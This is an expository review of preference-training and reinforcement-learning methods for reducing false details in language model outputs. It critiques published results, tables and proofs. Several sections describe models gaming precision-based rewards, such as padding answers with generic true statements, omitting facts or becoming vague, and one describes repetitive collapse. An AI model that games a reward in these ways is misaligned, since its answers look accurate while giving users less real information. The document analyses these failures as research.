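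The mask removes the reward for the false wedding date but doesn't add a penalty. The loss discourages that error only if it also appears in a rejected answer.

### Reliability gained and facts lost

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 8,046 questions and then asked it for 183 biographies, a task it wasn't trained on. FactScore, a different checker, split each biography into short facts. The table includes FactTune, an earlier method that uses standard DPO with pairs ranked by FactScore.

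| Model | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 16.83 | 31.57 | 30.29% |
| After FactTune | 15.93 | 23.97 | 37.97% |
| After Mask-DPO | 12.16 | 15.24 | 39.39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, for comparison | 23.58 | 31.59 | 40.47% |

Mask-DPO halved the number of incorrect facts, but it also removed 28% of the correct ones. FactTune reached nearly the same share of correct facts, with almost four more correct facts and nearly nine more incorrect ones per biography. Gu and colleagues note that their 8B model comes close to the 70B model. This is true of the share of facts that are correct, but the 70B model gave almost twice as many correct facts.

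On questions like those used in training, the share of correct sentences rose from 49.19% to 77.53%. Standard DPO on the same pairs reached 68.44%, so the mask added about nine points. However, ANAH-v2 provided both the training labels and these scores. The FactScore for the same answers rose from 19.43% to 25.56%, only about two points above the 23.43% for standard DPO.

The two checkers also give different results for how much correct information the model provided. ANAH-v2 counted 461 correct sentences before training and about 548 afterwards, while FactScore found almost the same number of correct facts per answer, 5.95 before and 5.90 after. Some of the extra sentences may therefore contain no facts. In a published example, the model was asked "What is a hei-tiki?" Before training, it said that this Māori pendant is carved from greenstone, which the reference document supports. After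 training, it left out the material and ended by saying it hoped the explanation was helpful.

The scoring rule could encourage this. An answer with one easy fact and four sentences of padding scores 100%, while the biography with nine true sentences and one false one scores 90%. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a related problem with DPO. More factual answers tend to be shorter, so models trained with DPO learn to write much shorter answers. To limit this, the paper uses only preference pairs whose lengths differ by no more than about 10%. Gu and colleagues describe no such limit.

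The Mask-DPO paper argues that its training changes what the model knows as well as which answers it prefers. Its evidence comes from sampling 256 answers to each question and keeping the best, which gave scores of 80.98% before training and 94.09% after. But the best answer is the one with the highest share of correct sentences, which a model can raise by saying less. Counting the correct facts in those answers would be a better test.

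The choice of training answers also affected accuracy. When the model wrote the chosen answers with access to the reference document and the rejected ones without it, training lowered the share of correct sentences to 39.43%, below its starting level. Lin and colleagues found the same effect with biographies.

### More topics or more questions

Someone with a fixed budget for checking answers can cover many topics thinly or a few in depth. Gu and colleagues compared the two approaches on questions about topics that weren't in the training data.

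| Training questions | Fewer topics, more questions on each | All 2,682 topics |
|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.04% (894 topics, 3 each) | 69.03% (1 each) |
| 5,364 | 71.56% (1,788 topics, 3 each) | 73.03% (2 each) |
| 8,046 | – | 77.53% (3 each) |

Covering more topics worked better at both sizes, although the second difference is small. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model mixes up facts about subjects it represents similarly, and that training on one subject helps separate it from its neighbours. In support of this, training on the topics closest to the test topics gave 73.43%, compared with 68.94% for the more distant ones. They measured closeness using Llama's internal representations. With representations from two other models, the gap was below one point.

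### The cost and errors of sentence labels

With 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions, the checker has to process about 257,000 answers. At roughly five sentences each, it must make well over a million judgments to produce about 8,000 pairs. Every question also needs a reference document.

Checkers also make mistakes, but the mask makes many of them harmless. If the checker wrongly rejects a true sentence in the chosen response, training ignores that sentence. A mistake does damage when the checker accepts a false sentence in the chosen response or rejects a true one in the other response. If it misses 20% of false sentences and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, the expected number of sentences pushed in the wrong direction for the two Einstein biographies is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, compared with five under standard DPO.

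The checker probably makes more mistakes on the training pairs than on ordinary answers, because the method pairs the highest-scoring of 32 answers with the lowest-scoring. The highest-scoring answer is more likely than average to contain errors that the checker missed, and the lowest-scoring one is more likely to contain true sentences that it wrongly rejected. These are the two kinds of mistake that affect the loss, so testing the checker on ordinary answers would underestimate the problem.

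Mask-DPO treats each sentence as a single unit, so even with a perfect checker it can penalise correct details that share a sentence with an error. If a rejected answer contains "Einstein was born in Ulm on 10 March 1879", it penalises the correct place, month and year along with the wrong day. Gu and colleagues expect labels for clauses or phrases to work better, but say that suitable checkers are lacking.

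### Changing one detail in a correct answer

A developer can avoid searching for the false words by starting with a correct answer and changing one detail. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) do this with DetailDPO, the method in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*. The model reads up to 15 regulatory documents and lists the requirements that apply to a facility. The correct list is the chosen response, and a copy with one wrong detail is the rejected one.

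| Type of error | Example | How DetailDPO makes the wrong version |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "70 MPa" becomes "75 MPa" | Multiplies the number by 0.8–0.9 or 1.1–1.2 |
| Unit | "70 MPa" becomes "70 bar", a tenth of the pressure | Changes the unit and keeps the number |
| Scope | "stationary storage" becomes "all storage systems" | Broadens or narrows the phrase |
| Obligation | "shall hold" a certificate becomes "should hold" | Replaces the key word |
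| Condition | "when pressure > 50 MPa" disappears | Changes or drops the condition |

The researchers made 13,000 pairs from 172 real and 150 synthetic documents, using 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. They reconstructed some of the Chinese standards from public summaries because they couldn't get the full text.

These invented errors don't always resemble the ones models make. In the researchers' main example, the limit is 70 MPa and the facility runs at 75 MPa. The untrained model gave the limit as 75 MPa, apparently copying the number from the question. DetailDPO's recipe can't produce that error, because it changes numbers by at least 10% and 75 is only 7% above 70. It also never deliberately copies a number from the question.

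The main measure is the detail error rate, the number of details the model gets wrong divided by the number in the correct answer. Its advantage over the share of correct sentences is that a model shouldn't be able to improve its score by saying less, because the denominator is fixed and a missing detail doesn't match the correct one. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, where standard DPO used randomly generated rejected answers.

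| Type of detail | Before training | Standard DPO | DetailDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 30% | 15% | 9% |
| Unit | 34% | 19% | 15% |
| Scope | 24% | 12% | 8% |
| Obligation | 27% | 14% | 10% |
| Condition | 26% | 13% | 10% |
| All details | 28% | 15% | 11% |

The paper's headline result is a reduction in the error rate of 61% relative to the untrained model and 42% relative to supervised fine-tuning. The 27% reduction relative to standard DPO is the fairest measure of what the one-detail pairs add, though part of it could come from a second term in the loss, which rewards accurate quotations from the documents. Without that term the error rate was 12%, so the pairs seem to account for most of the improvement over DPO.

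The method also worked on other models. The error rate fell from 22% to 8% for Qwen2.5-14B, from 14% to 6% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 31% to 13% for Llama-3.1-8B. Error rates remained higher for longer documents. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 22% to 8% with inputs of 8,000–16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), from 29% to 11% with 16,000–32,000, and from 36% to 15% with 32,000–64,000.

Liu and colleagues' results by length compare DetailDPO only with the untrained model, so they don't show the claimed growth with length in DetailDPO's advantage over generic preference training. The gap between the two models grows with length from 14 to 21 percentage points, but the relative reduction shrinks slightly, from 64% to 58%.

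### Does the gradient concentrate on the changed detail?

DetailDPO comes with a mathematical explanation of why it works. Let $\Delta_t$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$ in the chosen response, minus the same quantity for the rejected response. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction of $\sum_t \Delta_t$. Before the changed detail, the two responses are identical, so $\Delta_t = 0$. After it, the words are the same but the preceding text differs slightly, and the proof assumes that each of these terms has length at most $\varepsilon$. At the changed positions, a set called $\mathcal{P}$, it assumes that each has length at least $\delta$. The proof then claims, "by triangle inequality", that

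$$\Big\|\sum_{t\in\mathcal{P}}\Delta_t\Big\| \;\geq\; \sqrt{|\mathcal{P}|}\;\delta.$$

The triangle inequality doesn't give this. It puts an upper limit on the length of a sum, and the claim needs a lower one. Suppose two tokens change, with $\Delta_1 = (\delta, 0)$ and $\Delta_2 = (-\delta, 0)$. Both satisfy the assumption, but their sum is zero, not at least $1.41\,\delta$. Writing out the square shows what is missing:

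$$\Big\|\sum_{t\in\mathcal{P}}\Delta_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_{t\in\mathcal{P}}\|\Delta_t\|^2 + 2\sum_{s<t}\Delta_s\cdot\Delta_t.$$

The first sum is at least $|\mathcal{P}|\,\delta^2$, so the claim holds if the second sum isn't negative, for example if the gradients are at right angles or point in similar directions. The assumptions don't guarantee this. If only one token changes, no gradients can cancel, so the claim holds.

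DetailDPO should therefore help most with threshold and unit errors, which usually involve the fewest tokens. The results only partly fit this prediction. Compared with standard DPO, DetailDPO reduced threshold errors by 40% but unit errors by only 21%, the smallest relative improvement of the five error types. Scope errors, which involve longer phrases, fell by 33%.

Liu and colleagues also measured gradients during training and found them 3.8 times as large, on average, at the changed tokens as elsewhere. With randomly generated rejected answers, the ratio was 1.1. They present this as confirmation, but they compared the sizes of gradients at individual tokens, and the claim is about the sum of the gradients. A ratio of 3.8 also falls well short of the proof's condition that the number of shared tokens times $\varepsilon$ be less than $\sqrt{|\mathcal{P}|}\,\delta$. With one changed token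 and 50 shared tokens after it, $\delta$ would have to be more than 50 times $\varepsilon$.

That condition is stricter than necessary, because small gradients at the shared tokens can also cancel, so the explanation could still be roughly right. But these pairs are worth using because they lowered the error rate, and the proof adds little to that evidence.

### Correcting the model's own mistakes

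Other methods use errors the model actually made. Yoon, Song and Park (2025), in *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination*, trained models that answer questions about images. In their example, the model reads a clock as 11:20, and GPT-4 corrects the answer to 15:26. Their method, TL-DPO, computes the loss on "15:26" and "11:20" and ignores the rest of the sentence. A second term in the loss makes the correct answer less likely when a mask covers the clock.

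Yoon and colleagues prove that leaving out the other words doesn't change what the model should learn. The proof assumes that those words don't affect the reward, which is most of what it is meant to show. The assumption is reasonable when a correction changes only the time, but not when it also changes the style.

After training with TL-DPO, the share of LLaVA-1.5's image descriptions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 66.8% to 20.1%. The study compares TL-DPO with methods that used other training data, but not with standard DPO on the same pairs, so we can't tell how much of this large improvement came from restricting the loss. Results also varied by model. InternVL-2.5 improved on every test, while Qwen-VL-Chat made fewer such errors but did worse on all four tests of general ability.

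Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, separated the two effects. Their method, FIRE-MPO, edits a model's answer about a medical scan so that only the decisive phrase changes, such as "left lung" to "right lung". The edit corrects a wrong answer or introduces an error into a right one, and the correct version is used as the chosen answer. The loss rewards only the phrases that differ.

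One experiment compared different combinations of pairs and losses for training a medical model, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. On SLAKE, a set of questions about scans, standard DPO scored 62.0 when both answers in each pair followed the short style of the reference answers, and 64.3 when the pairs used minimally edited versions of the model's own answers. Replacing the DPO loss with FIRE-MPO's raised the score further, to 68.1. That last gain may not come entirely from confining the penalty to false words, because FIRE-MPO's loss also includes a term for altered images and a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

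That penalty proved essential for long answers. Without it, the score for chest X-ray reports fell from 80.70 to 58.42, well below the untrained model's 71.55. When the loss covers only a few words, little besides the penalty keeps the rest of the report from drifting. The same study also lists 58.42 for Mask-DPO, which has no such separate penalty. The overall averages match too, so the two entries may describe the same run. If they do, the result isn't an independent test of Mask-DPO's sentence labels. On a second model, Qwen3-VL-4B, Mask-DPO raised the report score from 72.18 to 75.11, so training without a separate penalty doesn't always lower the score.

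### When a revision changes more than the error

Language models asked to correct an answer often improve other things too. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLAIR, a method in which GPT-4-turbo makes small revisions to a model's answers to improve their clarity, correctness and engagement. In one example, it corrects the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three and adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. Training a model to prefer the revised answer over the original therefore rewards the embellishment as well as the right number.

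D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured the words shared by the two responses in a pair as a percentage of all the words in either. The average was 43% for revisions and 39% for two answers that the same model wrote independently. By this measure, the revisions changed much more than a single date. Training Llama-3-8B on 32,000 revision pairs with an anchored loss raised its score on MixEval-Hard, a broad test of ability, by 7.65 points. This result supports revision as a general method but doesn't measure its effect on false details.

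Unwanted differences in style between preferred and rejected responses can undermine training meant to teach facts. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), models first learned updated facts through further pretraining. Standard DPO then lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.844 to 0.485. The paper proposes finding pairs whose responses differ only in style and swapping their labels. With suitable weights, these pairs cancel the effect on style of the pairs that differ in facts. This method raised the score to 0.890.

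*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) studied hospital discharge instructions. An automatic detector found unsupported statements in a model's summaries, and the model revised the summaries to address them. DPO then trained the model to prefer each revised summary to the original. After this training, clinicians found 15 hallucinations in Llama-3.1-8B's summaries, down from 29.

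All of that reduction came from statements with no support in the patient's record, which fell from 21 to 7. The number of statements that contradicted the record stayed at 8. A model can fix an unsupported statement by leaving it out, but to fix a contradiction and keep the detail, it has to give the right fact. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the model having learned mainly to omit doubtful content. It doesn't seem to have omitted too much, since the clinicians' rating for relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90. The researchers also warn that the detector can flag supported statements and miss subtle errors, and training passes both kinds of mistake on to the model.

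### The missing coarser answer

Pairs that differ in one detail teach a model to give the right value instead of the wrong one, but not when to give neither. Suppose the chosen response says that Einstein was born on 14 March 1879 and the rejected one says 10 March 1879. Both give a full date, so nothing in the pair discourages giving one. Neither response gives the year alone, so the loss has no term for that answer.

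If the model has some knowledge of Einstein's birthday, training on the pair can strengthen it. For an obscure person, training may only make the model memorise one more date, which won't help with the next obscure person. DetailDPO largely avoids this problem because the documents in the prompt contain the right value, so the model doesn't have to answer from memory.

FIRE-MPO uses altered images to address a similar problem. When noise hides the part of the scan that shows the answer, the method reverses the pair, so the wrong answer becomes the preferred one. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues want to stop the model from committing to an answer without evidence. But if the two options are "left lung" and "right lung", the reversed pair rewards the model for committing to the wrong side instead. It would be better to prefer "the side isn't visible", or a coarser claim that the rest of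 the image supports. The reversed pairs raised the average score only from 69.34 to 69.72, and the score for X-ray reports fell slightly.

Pairs that differ in one detail can penalise an answer that is true but incomplete. DetailDPO sometimes creates the rejected answer by narrowing the scope of a rule, for example from "stationary storage" to "indoor stationary storage". A rule for all stationary storage also applies indoors, so the rejected answer is incomplete but not false. The omission is serious for someone checking compliance, so the penalty is probably right in that case. The same method applied to birth dates would train the model to avoid answering "1879" even when the year is the only part of the date it can give reliably.

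Adding pairs in which "1879" is preferred to a false exact date would fill the gap, but those pairs alone would teach the model to always give the year. *EAVer* (2026) shows how to avoid a similar shortcut when training a model to check facts. Within each of its 794 pairs, only the verdict on a claim differs. The correction is from "supported" to "unsupported" in 405 pairs and the reverse in 389, so a model can't satisfy them all by calling every claim unsupported. The equivalent for dates is to also include pairs in which the true exact date is preferred to the year, and to choose the kind of pair for each question based on what the model knows.

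## Why trained models become too vague, and what counters it

A model trained mostly on pairs that favour giving only the year may do so even when it could give the correct day. This is one form of over-conservative output, which is vaguer, shorter or more often withheld than it needs to be for the model to stay accurate. For example, a model that could correctly give Einstein's full date of birth might write only "the 1870s", leave his birth out of a biography, or decline to write the biography.

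Whether an answer is over-conservative depends on the model as well as the text. The answer "1879" is too vague if the model nearly always gets the day right, but it is a good answer if the model would be guessing the day. Instructions can cause over-conservatism, as can preference training. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received only instructions about when to abstain, and they wrongly abstained on 10% of answerable questions.

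### How a precision score hides vagueness

Many experiments on false detail report precision, the share of a model's claims that are true. Suppose one model writes a biography with 24 claims, of which 18 are true, and another writes one with only 4 claims, all true. The long biography scores 75% and the short one 100%, because precision counts the 6 false claims that the short one avoids but not the 14 true claims that it leaves out.

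Counting true claims shows when a model leaves claims out, because the count falls, for example from 18 to 4. Coarsening, which replaces a specific claim with a vaguer one, doesn't lower the count, since "Einstein was born on 14 March 1879" and "Einstein was born in the 1870s" each count as one true claim. A model can also keep the count high by adding general statements that nobody would dispute.

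Rewarding only error-free answers gives a model an even stronger incentive to be brief. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with a binary reward that penalises any factual inconsistency in an answer. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, an answer with 4 claims is free of errors 81% of the time, and one with 24 claims only 29%. A model can therefore get this reward more often by writing less, without getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

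### What unbalanced pairs teach

In pairwise training, vagueness can come from how developers collect the pairs. When a fact-checker finds a false date, the developer can easily make a pair with the year alone as the chosen answer and the false date as the rejected one. If the date is right, the developer may not make a pair because there is nothing to correct.

Let $q$ be the rate at which the developer keeps pairs that favour true detail, relative to pairs that reject false detail. Keeping fewer of them has the same effect as giving the other pairs a weight of $c = 1/q$ in the earlier derivation. If the exact answer is true with chance $p$, the best reward gap between it and the coarse answer is therefore

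$$d^{*} = \operatorname{logit}(p) + \log q.$$

A low $q$ lowers the gap by the same amount at every level of confidence. Training favours detail only when $p$ exceeds $1/(1+q)$.

| Relative rate $q$ | Shift in the gap, $\log q$ | Confidence needed before training favours detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 67% |
| 0.25 | −1.39 | 80% |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 91% |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 99% |
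| 0 | No lower limit | Never |

Suppose a model gives 1,000 exact dates and 600 are true. At $q = 0.1$, the developer makes 400 pairs that favour the year and only 60 that favour the exact date. The exact date is preferred in 13% of the pairs, although 60% of the exact dates were true. At $q = 0$, every pair favours the year. The loss keeps falling as the gap becomes more negative, so the model learns to avoid exact dates regardless of its confidence.

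Using equal numbers of the two kinds of pair doesn't solve the problem, because it sets the threshold at the share of exact answers that were true to begin with. If 800 of 1,000 exact dates are true and the developer keeps 200 pairs of each kind, $q$ is 0.25 and the threshold is 80%. If only 200 are true, the threshold is 20%, which encourages guessing. To get a threshold of 50%, the developer has to keep the natural proportions or use weights that restore them.

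Errors by the checker can have a similar effect even when every answer produces a pair. Suppose a checker accepts no false details but wrongly rejects 30% of true ones because its sources don't mention them. The exact answer then wins only 70% of the pairs in which it is true, and the confidence threshold for giving it rises from 50% to 71%. If the checker rejects half of the true details, no level of confidence is enough.

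*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) offers some indirect evidence that DPO treats scarce pairs this way. On data with majority and minority preferences, DPO widened the reward margin for majority pairs, while the margin for minority pairs stayed negative and kept falling. The evidence is indirect because those pairs reflected differences between people rather than in accuracy. A model trained on dates has an advantage, since its own uncertainty may help it distinguish questions from the two kinds of pair.

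A developer who knows $q$ can cancel the shift by giving each scarce pair a weight of $1/q$. This can't help when there are no such pairs. When there are only a few, the heavy weights may make the model memorise them.

### Lower coverage after CHAIR-DPO

Ranking answers on precision can also teach a model to be vague, even if the developer never compares an exact answer with a coarse one. Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) ranked image descriptions this way in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*. The model describes an image twice, and an object detector lists the objects it recognises in the image. Each description's CHAIR score is the share of the objects it mentions that aren't on the detector's list. The description with the lower score becomes the chosen response for DPO.

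CHAIR-DPO discards ties, which removed nearly 90% of the data and left about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its score doesn't measure omissions, so a description that names one real object and no others gets a perfect score. It also penalises true detail whenever the detector misses an object that the model correctly mentions.

The AMBER test measures coverage, which is how many of the objects in an image the description mentions. The table includes two other training methods, REVERSE and MFPO, which Compagnoni and colleagues used for comparison.

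| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Descriptions with an invented object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 51.7% |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 18.4% | 48.7% |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta = 0.3$ | 16.2% | 47.4% |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 14.7% | 46.6% |
| REVERSE | 10.2% | 26.9% |
| MFPO | 22.5% | 55.7% |

At $\beta = 0.2$, the model lost about a tenth of its original coverage, while the share of descriptions with an invented object fell by 58%. That is a good trade-off for most purposes, and far better than that of REVERSE, which nearly halved coverage. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point, and here it reduced both invented objects and coverage. The results were similar for a second model, LLaVA-MORE-8B, where the share of descriptions with invented objects fell from 38.4% to 14.2% and coverage fell from 53.2% to 49.7%.

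One published example shows both effects. Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B described a woman painting a wall, but also mentioned two other people and a chair that weren't there. After training, it left out those errors and added that she wore glasses, but it also left out a couch that the researchers hadn't marked as an error.

MFPO raised coverage while reducing invented objects, so losing coverage isn't inevitable. It adds a preference term for images and anchors that protect the chosen response, but the comparison doesn't show which of these helped. MFPO also left more descriptions with invented objects than CHAIR-DPO did.

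### Filtering pairs by length

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* ranks long answers by precision and pairs only answers of similar length. Llama-3.1-8B writes ten answers to each of about 4,000 questions. A program called VeriScore splits the answers into claims and checks each claim against web search results. For each question, the method chooses the pair with the largest difference in precision, if that difference exceeds 10 percentage points. This produced 3,700 pairs.

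Before DPO, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten answers to each of another 3,000 questions, with no limit on length. This raised average precision on six tests from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of true claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Selecting for precision alone would have this effect, though the new reasoning format the model also learned at this stage may have helped shorten its answers.

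DPO on the filtered pairs then raised precision to 67.8% and the number of true claims to 25.7, slightly more than the original model. The filter may well have helped, but the paper reports no run without it. However, GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the new answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance together

The paper's main method replaces fixed pairs with online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers and learns from their rewards. An answer with $F$ true claims out of $T$ earns

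$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(\text{preferred}).$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, and the third adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model.

The choice of $\lambda$ can change which of the two earlier biographies scores higher. The precision term is 18/25 = 0.72 for the long biography and 4/5 = 0.80 for the short one. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the totals before the relevance term are 0.75 and 0.82, so the short biography still scores higher. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.1 changes the totals to 1.01 and 0.96, which puts the long one ahead. The relevance term can also reverse the order. With $\mu = 0.1$ and no detail term, if the judge prefers the long biography, it scores 0.82 and the short one scores 0.80.

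The formula also sets a confidence threshold for each extra claim. If 18 of a response's 24 claims are true and the reward has no detail term, another claim raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 72% chance of being true. Adding the detail term with $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers that threshold to about 64%. A reward for detail therefore works partly by encouraging the model to include claims that are less likely to be true.

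The researchers tried several versions of the reward, starting each time from the fine-tuned model.

| Reward | Precision | True claims per answer | False claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
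| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Surprisingly, rewarding precision alone increased the number of true claims. The 1 added to the denominator may partly explain this, because an answer with 4 claims, all true, scores 0.80, while one with 50 claims, all true, scores 0.98. The paper still warns that optimising precision alone can make answers much shorter, and its fine-tuning stage did reduce the number of true claims.

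The reward for precision and detail appears to give the best result if we look only at claims. But its answers did worst with the judge, and the researchers found that the model had padded them with general statements that were true but less relevant. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. That answer is vague about Wildes despite its high precision and many true claims.

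Adding the relevance term largely fixed this. With all three terms, raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.1 added 11.4 true claims and 4.2 false ones per answer, so about 73% of the additional claims were true. The judge's preference fell below 50% again, which suggests some of the padding had returned.

The paper's main result comes from a model that uses only precision and relevance ($\lambda = 0$), so its 23% gain in true claims can't be credited to the detail term. All the claim counts come from VeriScore, with no human check, and none of the measures records whether a claim gives the day or only the decade.

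An independent rerun had much weaker results. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with this reward on a smaller budget of 400 steps. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on another set of factual questions, about a tenth of the published gains, and the model gave less detail. It often failed to use the required answer format, especially on short questions, so the training may have been too short. Still, the reward doesn't guarantee that precision and detail will both rise.

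### Comparing the number of claims or checking for missing facts

Asking a judge to prefer informative answers may not stop a model from becoming vague. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model learned to avoid errors by giving brief or uninformative answers. The researchers first added a reward for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, with accuracy set aside, but the number of claims barely increased. They suspect that the judge kept preferring the short answers because the long ones contained so many errors.

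A reward based on the number of claims relative to the original answer made the model write more. A biography that shrinks from 24 claims to 4 scores only about 0.17 out of 1. However, accuracy fell as the number of claims rose, and the researchers leave the balance between the two to be chosen for each application.

Another option is to list the facts an answer should contain and reward the model for including them. Padding about immigration law would then earn no reward in an answer about Leon Wildes. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a checklist, designed to stay within what the model knows. During training, the reward for recalling listed facts rose from about 0.4 to 0.75, while the reward for precision rose from 0.88 to nearly 0.98. These results are encouraging, but the model was trained to increase these rewards, so they are weaker evidence than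 results from a separate test.

### Guarding against collapse in AVPO

Vagueness and invention are both easier to measure when a model has to reconstruct a known text. As a language model processes text, it produces activations, lists of numbers that represent the text internally. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rebuild a short text from a single activation. One source text is about Carl Reiner hosting the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards on 9 March 2002. A poor reconstruction might be only "an award ceremony was held", or it might include the wrong host.

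The AVPO method first trains the model to reproduce source texts and then applies DPO. The model writes eight reconstructions of each text, and each reconstruction gets three scores, for gist, detail, and overlap with the source in names and numbers. For the gist and detail scores, another model answers a question using only the reconstruction, and a judge marks the answer against the source. The gist question is about the overall meaning, and the detail question is about something more specific.

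Training of this kind can make a model collapse, either by repeating itself or by writing the same text for different inputs. AVPO's rules for making pairs guard against this:

- The chosen reconstruction is the highest-scoring one that isn't heavily repetitive, meaning that fewer than half of its four-word sequences are repeats.
- The rejected reconstruction is the lowest-scoring of all eight, and it may be repetitive.
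- Their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, must differ by more than 0.2.
- The chosen reconstruction must match the source's names and numbers at least as well as the rejected one.

The last rule also discourages vagueness, because a generic summary can't beat a reconstruction that matches more of the names and numbers. Zhao and colleagues tested different rewards using one round of DPO on Qwen3-4B.

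| Reward | Gist | Detail | Names and numbers | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 | 0.8% |
| Gist only | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 | 3.1% |
| Detail only | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.219 | 1.5% |
| Names and numbers only | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 | 1.2% |
| Gist and detail | 0.341 | 0.417 | 0.211 | 4.8% |
| All three | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 | 4.6% |

Rewarding gist improved the detail score more than rewarding detail did, possibly because some of the detail questions were about theme, tone or intent, which overlap with gist. Each text also had only one detail question. Both question-based rewards reduced the overlap in names and numbers, so a higher detail score didn't mean that the model kept more exact details.

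The judge's instructions also give zero to both a vague answer and a wrong name or date, so the model has no reason to prefer "a ceremony" to a false host. The overlap measure scores a wrong detail lower than an omission. If the source contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024" and the reconstruction contains "Alice" and "London", the score is 0.4. Leaving out "London" raises it to 0.5. Adding a city improves the expected score only if the guess has more than a 25% chance of being right. This is a weak deterrent to guessing, but the judge's instructions provide none.

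The guards only partly worked. When Qwen3-4B learned to read activations from Llama-3.1-8B, four rounds of DPO raised the average of the gist and detail scores from 0.389 to 0.624. Different inputs almost never produced identical texts. But the share of repetitive outputs rose from 1.5% to 36.6%, and the share of questions answered fell from 96.5% to 88.9%. The filter may have been too lenient, since it can still let a reconstruction be chosen when 40% of its sequences are repeats.

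Filtering also doesn't guarantee that a pair teaches the model anything about detail. In pairs made from Wikipedia texts, the chosen reconstruction had the higher detail score only 61.8% of the time, and both scores were zero in 22.6% of pairs. After one round of DPO, a model based on Llama-3.1-8B recovered less detail from Wikipedia texts in the final layer than it had before. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of that loss to collapsed outputs and say that weak training on detail produced less improvement to offset it.

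A test on 250 clinical summaries shows why vagueness has to be judged against what a model could have known. After four rounds, AVPO gave a false patient name in 10% of cases, compared with 87–99% for three earlier methods. It gave the right name in only 3% of cases, but the earlier methods did so in only 1–9%, so leaving out the name was usually sensible. The losses on age and sex are more worrying because the model could recover these details before training. Before DPO, it got the age right to within two years in 49% of cases and the sex right in 96%. After DPO, it did so in 27% and 70%.

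### Adjusting the demand for specificity in SpeciaRL

Rewarding detail can push a model to give more specific answers than its knowledge supports. In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) set the required level of detail separately for each example. Their method, SpeciaRL, applies reinforcement learning to image classification and doesn't use preference pairs.

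The researchers started with Qwen2.5VL-7B, a model that names the main object in a photo. It gave a generic answer, such as "dog" for a Samoyed, for 39% of photos of flowers, food and pets, and for 75% of photos of cars and aircraft. When they took the best of 64 answers to each photo, those figures fell to 19% and 25%. They conclude that the model often has the knowledge but doesn't express it. This probably overstates the model's knowledge, because some of the 64 answers could be right by luck. A model guessing at random among ten breeds would name the right one at least once in 64 attempts 99.9% of the time.

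During training, the model gives ten answers to each photo, and a judge rates each answer on a five-level scale, which runs from worst to best as wrong, abstention, generic, less specific and exact. Answers that match the highest rating among the ten earn 1, and the rest earn 0.

Suppose the photo shows a golden-winged warbler. If the model's most specific correct answer is "warbler", that answer earns 1, while "bird" and the incorrect "blue-winged warbler" earn 0. If one of its answers is "golden-winged warbler", only that answer earns 1. If every answer that names something is wrong, abstaining earns 1. The model therefore doesn't lose reward for being vague about a bird that it never identifies more precisely.

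The researchers trained the model on 3,000 photos of birds and tested it on the other subjects. Correctness is the share of answers that aren't wrong, so generic answers and abstentions count as correct. Specificity is how detailed those answers are on average, from 0.25 for an abstention to 1 for an exact answer. The harmonic mean combines the two and is low if either is low.

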